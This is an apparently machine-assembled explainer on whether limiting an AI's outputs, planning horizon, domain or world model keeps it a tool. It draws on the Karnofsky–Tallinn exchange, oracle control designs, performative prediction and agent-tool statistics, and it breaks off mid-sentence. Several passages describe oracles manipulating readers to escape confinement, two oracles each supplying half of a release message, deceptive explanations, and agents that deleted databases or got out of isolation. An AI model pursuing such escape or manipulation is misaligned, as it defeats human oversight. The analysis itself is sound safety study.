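# What makes an AI system narrow enough to be a tool: action space, planning horizon, domain breadth and world-model scope

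## What are the four ways in which an AI system can be narrow?

In discussions of AI safety, a *tool* is a system that computes and presents results to a person, who then decides whether to act, as with software that draws a route on a map. An *agent* selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, as a car does when it drives the route by itself. Some people who expect AI to become very capable want it to remain a tool, so that a person decides whether its results are acted on. One common proposal for keeping it a tool is to keep it narrow. "Narrow" usually means that a system does a single kind of task, but people also use the word for systems that have few possible outputs, plan only a short way ahead, or have knowledge of only a small part of the world. A system can have one of these four limits without the others.

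### The Google Maps proposal

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was evaluating the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on giving superhuman AI goals compatible with human ones. He raised his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky asked why an advanced AI could not work roughly as Google Maps does. The user enters a goal, and the program returns instructions for reaching it, with a display for inspecting the steps. If the user dislikes the plan, he adds a constraint and gets another. The program then stops and leaves the user to carry out the plan.

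Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a few lines of code, which come to this:

1. Turn the user's request into a scoring rule, *U*.
2. Take each action *a* on a fixed list and predict its outcome, *f*(*a*, *D*), from a fixed body of data *D*.
3. Keep the action with the highest score, *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)).
4. Report that action to the user, with predictions for different times and conditions.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool displays the best action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well, while an agent executes the best action. He argued that programmers can replace the execute instruction with a display instruction wherever the calculating and executing steps can be separated, as they could in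 nearly all existing software. His examples included the chess engine Rybka and IBM's quiz program Watson, which had played *Jeopardy!* as an agent but could just as well have listed its top answers with their scores. He granted that such a program might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anybody, since none of its code instructs it to bring anything about.

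The calculation is the same in both programs. On Karnofsky's account, then, a tool doesn't have to be narrow. It could draw on every recorded fact, plan decades ahead and take questions on any subject, as long as it only displayed its results. Google Maps makes such a tool sound harmless, but in 2012 it was narrow in every respect: it produced maps and directions, for trips of a few hours, using a model of streets and traffic. Someone reassured by this example can't tell which of these limits makes it reassuring.

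Tallinn made a similar objection in May 2011. He wrote that a general AI modeled on Google Maps had to be one of two things. It could be a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well below human level in some crucial respect, such as programming or predicting people. Or it could be an oracle (a system that only answers questions), which seemed safe because he and Karnofsky were imagining it working in a narrow domain. Karnofsky replied that he did not mean the system to be narrow. Tallinn then accepted, for the sake of argument, a version that outperformed the best human teams at every intellectual task. He gave a probability of under 10%, and probably under 1%, that the first general AI would take this form, have no side effects and never be used to build a different kind of AI. Karnofsky thought the form overwhelmingly likely. Neither man had data for this, as both indirectly acknowledged.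 Karnofsky attributed the disagreement to differing intuitions, and Tallinn cited a rule of thumb about claims with too many "ands" in them.

Karnofsky called his tool "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He argued that the danger would come from the user, and that the Singularity Institute's research did not address that. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a later post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recalled thinking that the tool–agent distinction was a likely reason why so few experts worried about AI's goals. He said that he had since changed his view, but that change concerns the experts and leaves open whether the distinction is sound.

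### Four limits on one loop

The four limits are easier to tell apart if we use a standard picture of an AI system as a loop of perceiving and acting. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. For example, a self-driving car's cameras register a cyclist ahead, the software picks an action, the car brakes, the gap widens, and the cameras register a new scene that the software uses to choose its next action. With a tool, a person has to complete the loop by acting on the output. A route planner takes in traffic reports and displays a route, but nothing on the road changes until somebody drives.

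*Action space* is the set of outputs a system can produce that affect anything outside it. It belongs at the point where the loop passes from the system to the environment. A route planner's action space consists of maps and lists of turns. The drives themselves are the user's, even though the program may score a great many of them before it draws one. (Karnofsky's code has a variable called "all possible actions", which invites confusion here: it holds options that the program evaluates for somebody else to carry out.)

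The actions in a large action space can have less serious consequences than those in a small one. A chat assistant that picks 100 word-fragments in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies, but all of them are text on a screen. A system driving a car controls only the steering, accelerator and brake, but it can kill someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel try to capture the consequences with a grade they call efficacy, which combines how much a system can alter its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the system reaches the world only through people. On their scale, a system with constrained powers in the physical world gets the same grade as one with intermediate powers exercised through people. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, looks at flexibility instead. Her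 scale runs from a factory robot with a fixed set of movements, to a delivery robot that picks from a wider set according to circumstances, to a household robot that combines tools in new ways.

*Planning horizon* is how far ahead a system takes consequences into account when choosing an output. In terms of the loop, it is the number of future turns that count towards the present choice. A chess engine that gives up its queen now for a checkmate eight moves later has a horizon of at least eight moves. Planning horizon is separate from how long a system runs, so a thermostat may work for twenty years while responding only to the present temperature. Horizons are measured in moves for chess engines and in steps or hours for software agents, with no obvious way to convert between them.

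*Domain breadth* is the range of tasks a system can do competently, and *generality* is a measure of that range. One could test this by giving the system a different job in a different environment and seeing whether it still does well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale runs from a single game, to a family of related tasks such as board games, to several domains that need different cognitive abilities, to everything the human mind can do.

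A *world model* is whatever in a system allows it to predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. The system uses it after observing the environment and before choosing an action. *World-model scope* is which parts of the world the model covers, which is separate from how accurate it is about them. A chess engine's model is exact, because the rules fix the position that follows any move, but it covers only the board. A chat assistant's model has many errors but covers medicine, contract law and how people respond to flattery. In Karnofsky's program, the world model is the prediction step, *f*. Tallinn named this step when Karnofsky asked which of the program's functions worried him, and later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems underneath.

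Each of the four limits corresponds to a part of Karnofsky's code. Domain breadth depends on which requests the scoring rule can express, world-model scope on what the prediction step covers, and the planning horizon on how far into the future predicted outcomes still affect the score. Only the last line, the report, concerns the action space, so replacing "execute" with "display" changes that limit alone. His critics have pressed hardest on whether this change is enough, since an answer can have large effects through the person who reads it.

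Other authors use different dimensions, usually to describe how agentic a system is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists attributes of agentic AI drawn from 21 scholarly works. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Bent has five dimensions, including temporal coherence, by which she means consistent operation over time through memory. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses autonomy, generality and intelligence. These dimensions overlap considerably with the four forms of narrowness. Generality is domain breadth, efficacy is close to action space, and goal complexity is related to planning horizon, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using the length of a plan as a proxy for goal complexity.

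Autonomy is not one of the four, though Bent includes it, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. How far a system works without a person's direction is very nearly what "tool" means, so counting low autonomy as a kind of narrowness would make it true by definition that narrowness can make a system a tool. The interesting claim is that some other limit, one that a designer could build in, keeps the person in charge.

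### Six systems compared

A system's *narrowness profile* is its position on each of the four dimensions. The entries below are judgements about typical systems of each kind, and nobody has measured them.

| System | Action space | Planning horizon | Domain breadth | World-model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner (Google Maps in 2012) | Narrow: maps and directions on a screen | Short: one trip | Narrow: finding routes and places | Narrow: roads and traffic |
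| Chess engine | Narrow: a few dozen legal moves in most positions | Long: many moves ahead, up to the end of the game | Narrow: one game | Narrow: the board and the rules |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow: a three-dimensional shape for a given molecule | None to speak of: each prediction stands alone | Narrow: one scientific task | Narrow: how sequences of amino acids fold |
| Self-driving car | Few controls, with serious physical effects | Seconds for a manoeuvre, a whole trip for the route | Narrow: driving | Middling: streets, vehicles and how nearby people move |
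| Chat assistant without tools | Any text, addressed to a person | Short in most uses: the current reply or conversation | Wide | Wide, including people |
| Coding agent | Wide: commands, changes to files, often network access | Long: many steps, sometimes hours of work | Wide, though its makers aim it at software | Wide |

The chess engine is the clearest example of a system that is narrow in some ways but not others. It plans further ahead than most software, but its action space, domain and world model are narrow. A long planning horizon is therefore a poor test of whether a system is an agent, since Karnofsky reasonably listed the chess engine among his tools. The protein-structure predictor is narrow in all four ways and is probably closest to what people mean when they call for narrow AI.

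Which of two AI systems is narrower depends on the dimension being compared. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car at level 2 of 5 for generality and level 4 for efficacy, and ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, at level 3 for generality and level 2 for efficacy, so the chatbot is broader but the car is more consequential. Their rating of AlphaGo, the Go program, is a reason to treat goal complexity and planning horizon as separate dimensions. The program gets only level 2 for goal complexity because it pursues one unified goal, but it does so through a complex sequence of moves and would score high on planning horizon.

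The chat assistant's planning horizon is the entry most open to dispute. The assistant can write a five-year business plan without the plan's consequences influencing which words it produces, and a user who sees only the text cannot easily tell whether those consequences influenced it.

### The model and the system around it

The last two rows of the table may describe systems that use the same AI model. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. People use a deployed system, which includes the model, the software around it, the data it can reach, and the permissions its operator has granted. Ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated calls is usually called a *scaffold*. A language model that returns text becomes a coding agent when a scaffold reads some of that text as commands, runs them on a computer, feeds the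 results back in as the next input, and calls the model again until the job is done. The model's parameters are the same as they were in the chat assistant, but the system's action space has grown from words on a screen to whatever the computer permits, and its planning horizon has grown from a single reply to an afternoon's work.

Tallinn described this in 2011, before there were language models to do it with. He worried that someone could connect Karnofsky's tool to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried out whatever came back. For example, the program could keep querying the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that it would "probably though not definitely" be easy to turn the tool into an agent this way, and added that a program able only to send data might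 accomplish less than a well-funded human could.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with the environment and tools that its operators give it. Bent counts language models with access to tools as an edge case in her scheme, because whether they are agents depends on how they are implemented.

A scaffold affects some of the four dimensions more than others. It almost entirely determines the action space. It also strongly affects the planning horizon, because a model with no memory between calls has trouble pursuing anything for long, and a scaffold can supply that memory. It has less power over domain breadth. It may give the public access to only a small part of what the model can do, as when a general model answers questions about parcels for a delivery firm, but the model keeps its other abilities. World-model scope comes mostly from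 training, although a connection to outside sources can extend it. "Narrow" may therefore describe a model or a product, and which one it describes affects how long the description is likely to stay true. Whoever controls the scaffold can lift a limit that exists only there by editing some software, whereas a limit that comes from training generally takes more training to remove.

Google Maps now illustrates this. In March 2026 Google added Ask Maps, a chatbot built on its general-purpose model Gemini, to the app. Jacobs, in *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"*, described it handling a request for a cosy vegetarian restaurant halfway between two places in New York, with a table for four at seven. Once the user had decided, Maps could complete the reservation with one tap. Google said that at first the recommendations drew only on Maps data, not on services such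 as Gmail. By August, according to Engadget's *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food, reserve hotels*, the chatbot could take food orders, and users could choose to connect it to their Gmail and let it remember past conversations. For hotels, it compared prices and checked availability, then sent the user to a partner's website to book. In November, Steele (2026), in *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*, reported more new features, including itineraries for an afternoon's shopping or a trip of several days across several states.

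The current Google Maps chatbot is broader on all four dimensions than the 2012 program Karnofsky had in mind. It may still be a tool, because the user chooses among its suggestions. In Google's August demonstration, the chatbot listed places for avocado toast, and a Google executive picked one before the order was sent. But the 2012 version's narrowness also helped keep it a tool, while the current one relies almost entirely on the user's choice. The underlying model was broad from the start. Restricting it to Maps data in March was a deployment decision, and Google relaxed the restriction within five months.

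### Two tests for each limit

Any proposal to keep AI a tool by keeping it narrow must pass two tests for each dimension of narrowness it relies on.

One question is whether the limit is sufficient. If a system stays strictly within it but is unrestricted in the other three ways, does a person still make the decision to act? A single clear counterexample shows that the limit cannot serve as the definition of a tool. The limit might still be worth having, just as a speed limit is worth having although it does not make a car safe.

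The other is whether a regulator or buyer can measure where a deployed system stands on the dimension without relying on the developer's word, and notice when a new scaffold has moved it. A limit that can't be measured this way could be sound in theory but useless in a law or contract. Current practice falls well short of this. Bent describes her gradings of example systems as purely illustrative, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that measurable indices for their dimensions remain to be developed. The two schemes also disagree about basic chatbots. Bent holds that they have no meaningful impact on their environment and so are not agents, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 an intermediate grade for efficacy because its replies can influence how people think and decide.

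## Does limiting what a system can output make it a tool?

If a designer restricts a system's outputs so that it cannot act directly, it has to get a person to act for it, and the person can refuse. The restriction also works without anyone understanding the model. Designers usually build it into the surrounding software, so it holds regardless of what the model has learned, and an inspector can read the list of permitted outputs without interpreting the model's parameters.

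Accidents with deployed agents support this. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the damage to the agents' access to tools that could take irreversible actions. If the same models had only been able to write text, their errors would have been bad advice, which a person would have had to act on to cause the damage.

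### Oracles

The most developed proposals of this kind concern oracles, which only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined several methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow design. Armstrong (2013) granted that oracles are not particularly safe, because people can fall for tricks or come to depend on the answers, but held that they are still "strictly safer" than general AIs.

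A system that can only output answers can still affect the world through whoever reads them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider the worst case, reasoning that a design that is safe there will also be safe in milder cases. They assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that maximises a numerical reward and gets the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement. They also assume that at least one of its available answers would eventually lead to its release. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give such an answer to any question, so they propose two designs that would not.

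Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the question is what profit a company will make next quarter:

1. The oracle produces a number, *o*.
2. Usually, the operators shut the oracle down at once with a reward of zero, and only then read the number.
3. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the number from everybody. It waits for the real profit, *F*, and pays a reward that is larger the closer *o* came to *F*.

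One suitable reward is −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* is the expected profit. The oracle can't gain reward by persuading a reader to release it, because it has already received a reward of zero by the time anybody reads its answer. When the reward does depend on the answer, nobody reads the answer, so the oracle can increase its reward only by being accurate.

The drawback is that the forecasts predict what would happen if nobody saw them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, the companies made 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If it was published, a company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, because investors and customers reacted to it. A company heading for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 when the network forecast 6. Training reduced the network's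 error to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

The automatic scorer must also be secure against manipulation and able to measure the outcome. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useless unless someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. When an answer is hidden, the operators must also not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the imagined world that the oracle plans with, so the operators never have to give up a real answer.

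Their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks from a short list of answers that the operators have judged safe. At the extreme, the list is "yes" and "no". Operators could make a longer list by estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones, though Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating it. People always read these answers, so an answer can bring about the thing it predicts. For example, naming a share as the one that will rise most next week may be enough to make it rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. When answers are hard to score, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the recommended project and a random one from the list, and basing the reward on how much better the recommended one did.

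Answers that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. Suppose the operators trust any 5-bit message, of which there are 32, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half, since 32 × 32 is 1,024, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If the operators can't score either half until both have arrived, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them both released.

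Of the two designs, only the low-bandwidth oracle relies on a small action space. A counterfactual oracle can print as much as its operators like, and its safety comes from the reward. An outsider can count the items on the low-bandwidth oracle's list of answers, but has to trust the developer about what the reward was and whether training produced a system that pursues it. The list isn't enough by itself either, since Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that the low-bandwidth oracle maximise only the reward for its next answer, which limits its planning horizon.

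### Advice that nobody can check

Being able to refuse a program's recommendation protects people only to the extent that they can judge the recommendation. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute made this objection to Karnofsky's plan-displaying program in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). If Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommended a pawn move to avoid losing the game, the full reason would be a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, too many for a person to check. Similarly, if a planning program recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, nobody could confirm even that the protein would fold as predicted. Software can now predict the folded shapes of many proteins, but a user who relies on it is trusting one program to check another, at least until a laboratory makes the protein.

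Yudkowsky argued that requiring plans the user can understand brings a new problem, because the program must then choose among explanations according to their predicted effect on the reader. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies, accurately, that he will soon die, having predicted that reading this will lead him to take his own life, which would end the disease at no cost. Scoring the program on the outcome instead of on the accuracy of the user's beliefs would permit a false explanation, as long as it led the user to do something that scored well. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any such failure was certain, but he objected that nobody had turned the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a safe specification.

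This objection is weak against Google Maps as it was in 2012, which displayed every route in the same format. It is stronger against a chat assistant, which developers train partly on people's ratings of its replies. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen notes that raters are easily fooled by text that is fluent but wrong, or that lies outside their knowledge. Training on such ratings favours wording that people approve of, which may not leave them better informed.

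Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a program finds the two prime numbers that multiply to a given large number, the user can confirm the result with one multiplication. A timetable with no clashes is also hard to construct and easy to check. In such cases, restricting the system to giving answers leaves the user with a real decision that takes little effort. But how easy an answer is to check depends on the question, so restricting the kinds of output a system can give doesn't ensure that the user can check them. People also check less as they come to trust a system, and drivers who follow satellite navigation lose some of the skill they would need to overrule it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what a human's approval of a suggestion achieves.

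### Predictions that change what they predict

An answer can also have effects that none of its readers chose. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so the bank charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default.

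Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For illustration, suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to that chance. If the forecaster says 70%, the coin lands heads 74% of the time. If he keeps correcting his forecast to match the new chance, he ends up at 75%, where the two agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*. Yet the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because an exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. So a system that outputs a single number, and was designed only to be accurate, can score better with an exaggerated forecast that shifts the outcome than with one that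 matches the true chance.

Whether a real system does this depends on how its developers train it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish *learning*, fitting the model to the world as it is, from *steering*, using predictions to move the world. In the coin example, repeated retraining leads to 75%, not 83%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the measure of error is well behaved and small changes in the model have only modest effects on outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports more broadly that any method that learns from a stream of data and meets a standard guarantee on its accumulated error converges to stability, however the world responds to the predictions. Ordinary retraining therefore gives no particular reason to expect the exaggerated forecast, though it tends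 to produce forecasts that are right partly because they influence the outcome.

YouTube's recommender is a commercial example of steering. According to Gwern, it used to predict which video a user would watch next. Engineers then retrained it with reinforcement learning, in which a system is rewarded for the results of its choices, so that it would account for later effects on the user. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The system's output was a list of videos both before and after the change.

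Route planners have effects of this kind on traffic. Many drivers act on the same advice, and if each takes his fastest route, all of them can end up slower than if one of the roads had been closed (Braess's paradox). People regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles, though Gwern cites these accusations without any measurements. Drivers can ignore the suggested route, but nobody is asked to approve the resulting traffic pattern. Gwern suggests that Google Maps has become an agent in disguise, because Google tests variations of it on users to increase usage, and because the app receives data from roads that its own advice has altered. That seems a better description of the business that runs the app than of the program that finds a route.

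The effects of a prediction may be welcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a forecast of a disease's spread can prompt drastic action that stops the spread and so makes the forecast wrong. But even when a system can only make predictions, the developer or the training process still determines which effects those predictions will have.

### Text that runs as code

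In the cases so far, a person reads every output. When a scaffold passes a model's text straight to a computer's command line, no one can read it first and refuse to act on it. Limiting the model to text then limits very little, because any program can be written as text, and a command of a dozen characters can erase a disk.

Removing one capability may not help much if a more general one remains. Stein observes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive in three ways: through a tool made for that purpose, through a browser with the user's login details, or by running code with the right access token. Removing the Drive tool leaves the other two. A common safeguard is to run the code on an isolated machine, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that supposedly isolated agents had reached real systems.

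### The pressure to let tools act

Gwern gives two reasons to expect that people will not be content with systems that only advise. The economic reason is that users will pay to remove the human step, which takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of human review. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. If AI cuts the nine hours to six minutes, the review takes up ten-elevenths of the total, and skipping it makes the job eleven times faster.

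The reviewer may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Yudkowsky made a related point against Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. He argued that most software acts without a person's approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

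The evidence on current practice is more mixed. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents in which 68% restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. K. Eric Drexler (*Reframing Superintelligence*, 2019) argued that narrow tools would win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Gwern also concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. The time saved by skipping human review matters less when another step takes much longer, such as a drug trial that lasts three years whether or not a doctor spends a day reviewing the candidate. Still, as systems improve, users will lose more by following a rule that keeps people in the loop, and whoever enforces it should expect them to look for ways around it.

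Gwern also argues that choosing what to compute and what to learn from is a form of action, so a system that makes these choices will be better even at pure prediction. Suppose the right answer changes from no to yes at some point on a line. Locating that point to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of a thousand randomly picked examples, but only about ten if the learner can keep asking for the example halfway between the closest "no" and "yes" it has seen. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and playing against itself then raised it from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough data can always match a tool, because it can learn to do nothing but communicate whenever acting doesn't help.

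Most of these choices, however, have no effect outside the system. A Go program that learned by playing itself can still only display a recommended move, so its action space is as small as if it had learned from books. The argument supports letting a tool direct its own learning, which doesn't require letting it act on the world. This distinction is harder to maintain when learning needs fresh data. A web search sends something out, usually with slight effects, but a laboratory experiment may have serious ones. Gwern also quotes a warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a powerful enough internal search might arrive at plans for acquiring more computing resources or removing people who could interrupt it. Those plans would still need some route out of the system, which is a reason to keep the action space small even if that isn't enough protection by itself.

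### Counting outputs in bits

A small action space should at least be easy to measure. The natural unit is the *bit*, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a system can produce *N* different outputs, each output carries at most log₂ *N* bits:

| Output | Possible outputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| One answer from a list of 32 | 32 | 5 |
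| Twenty yes/no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| A reply of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000⁵⁰⁰ | About 8,300 |

A *token* is a word or word fragment that a language model uses to build text. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so 500 tokens carry about 8,300 bits.

An inspector who knows the interface can do this calculation without access to the model. A system that answers one yes/no question a day can give enough information within three weeks to pick out one plan from a million, so it is less restricted than it seems. The table also shows that a single reply from a chat assistant carries more than 1,600 times as much information as Armstrong and O'Rourke's 5-bit message, which puts the assistant far from any oracle they would call low-bandwidth.

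But the number of bits in an output doesn't indicate how serious its consequences could be. A switch that turns on a lamp and a switch that launches a missile each carry one bit. The count also doesn't depend on who or what receives the output. The same 8,300 bits may be a poem on a screen or a program that a computer is about to run. If a regulator set a limit in bits low enough to block the poem, it would still allow the missile launch.

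### Counting effects instead

A better measure would count what the outputs can bring about. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one, which they called *empowerment*. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives their definition as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of *n* actions to the state of the world at the end of it:

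empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*ₙ)

Here *A* is the sequence of actions, *S*ₙ is the state after *n* steps, and *p*(*a*) is a way of choosing among sequences. *I* is the mutual information between *A* and *S*ₙ, which is the number of bits an observer of the final state would learn about which actions led to it. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the system could do, not what it is likely to do. If each sequence leads to a definite result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that it is zero when every action leads to the same next state. For example, a panel of a thousand disconnected buttons offers about 10 bits of output but zero empowerment.

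Empowerment can reflect whether the user is really deciding, which a count of outputs cannot. Suppose a system proposes one of a million plans. If the user carries out whatever it proposes, there are a million possible results and the system has about 20 bits of empowerment, as much as if it acted directly. If the user can check the plans and would reject all but four, the system can still propose any of the million, but there are only five possible results (the four plans or nothing), so its empowerment falls to 2.3 bits.

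The lamp and the missile still have equal empowerment, at one bit each, because the measure counts distinguishable results regardless of how much they matter to people. It also depends on which results are included. The measure was designed for an agent's own point of view, and *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) explains that only information the agent can both act on and perceive contributes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a chosen "sensor" to select the parts of the future state that matter. This is a problem for safety because a system may harm people it cannot observe. Auditors would have to choose the relevant states themselves, and a developer could lower the figure by leaving some out.

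The 2005 definition also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so it understates the influence of a system that reacts to events. *Goal Revelation* uses a version that allows for reactions and counts the states along the way, and its value is always at least as high. Both versions require a model of how the environment responds to each action. *Efficient Empowerment* said the standard calculation took too much computation for a robot to do while operating, and nobody has a comparable model of how a city or a market would respond to a chat assistant. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a narrower quantity, *performative power*, which is how far a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. A regulator might be able to estimate this by showing different predictions to different groups of users, but the estimate would apply only to the predictions and those users.

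### What 177,000 agent tools can do

Stein takes a more practical approach and looks at what people connect to their agents. The study covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 through which software offers tools to AI agents. Here, "tool" means a single function that an agent can call, such as one that sends an email, rather than a system that leaves decisions to a person. Developers publish these functions in bundles called servers. Stein started with 73,338 possible servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, verified 19,388 of them, and found 177,436 tools on the verified servers.

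Five attributes describe how a tool enlarges an agent's action space:

- **Direct impact:** whether the tool lets the agent perceive (read data), reason (analyse it) or act (change something outside).
- **Generality:** whether the tool works in a constrained setting, such as one company's payment service, or an unconstrained one, such as the open web.
- **Task domain:** what kind of work the tool supports, with a rating of how consequential the decisions in that occupation are.
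- **Geography:** where people download the tool.
- **AI co-authorship:** whether an AI coding assistant helped to write it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, did most of the sorting. Fourteen people with advanced degrees each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time on direct impact. Six experts agreed with it only 72% of the time on generality, which is weak for such an important distinction.

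| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Share of new servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. About half of the downloads whose location Stein could trace came from the United States. Most action tools support occupations with medium stakes. The exception is finance, which has far more tools than we would expect given its high stakes. Servers that let agents act made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads, so agents tend to act in the settings where their operators have the least control.

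The generality attribute captures how widely a tool can be used, which a count of bits misses. A click on an ordinary computer screen selects one of about two million points, or about 21 bits of information, but an agent that can keep clicking can do most of what a person does at a computer. Stein notes that this generality also makes such tools harder to govern. A regulator can see what a tool for transferring cryptocurrency is for, but a browser tool may download a necessary file or malware.

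The usage figures call for some caution because they count downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers, and treat each installation of a server as a use of every tool on it. A download doesn't show that any agent ever called the tool, and the figures leave out private tools. The stakes ratings belong to whole occupations, so a program that processes medical images gets medicine's high rating although it can't prescribe anything. Stein suggests that later work should grade actions by how long their effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, which would begin to distinguish a system that controls a lamp from one that controls a missile. The figures also don't measure how often an agent has to ask permission, because that depends on how its operator configures it. The method relies on people publishing tools for agents, and Stein expects it to stop being useful if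 agents start building their own tools as they need them.

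## Does a short planning horizon make it a tool?

A short planning horizon isn't enough to make a system a tool. A car's airbag controller plans only a few hundredths of a second ahead, and few systems have a shorter horizon, but it detects a crash and fires the airbag without a person deciding to. A short horizon isn't necessary either, since a chess engine that only displays its moves is a tool even though it plans far ahead.

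People who propose short horizons usually have a more modest aim than making the system a tool, which is to reduce its incentive to deceive or get around the person who is supposed to decide. Limiting the system's outputs doesn't change what it selects them for. It may still do better by deceiving or getting around that person if distant results count, but it usually gains nothing by doing so if only the next moment counts. How far this holds depends on which of at least four meanings of "horizon" is intended.

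### Four kinds of horizon

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a bug in its software. The *training horizon* is how far ahead the agent's training counted reward, which might be only the next command or everything up to the finished fix. *Look-ahead* is how many steps of consequences the agent works out before it picks a command. *Task length is* the longest fix it can complete, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Running time* is how long it works before it stops or a person steps in.

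The general definition of planning horizon is how far ahead consequences can be and still influence a choice. Look-ahead matches this definition most closely, and a long training horizon is one thing that produces it. Task length and running time are easier to observe, and people often mistake them for measures of how far ahead a system plans.

In reinforcement learning, developers usually set the training horizon with a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. Training multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. If the system earned 1 point at every step for ever, the total would be

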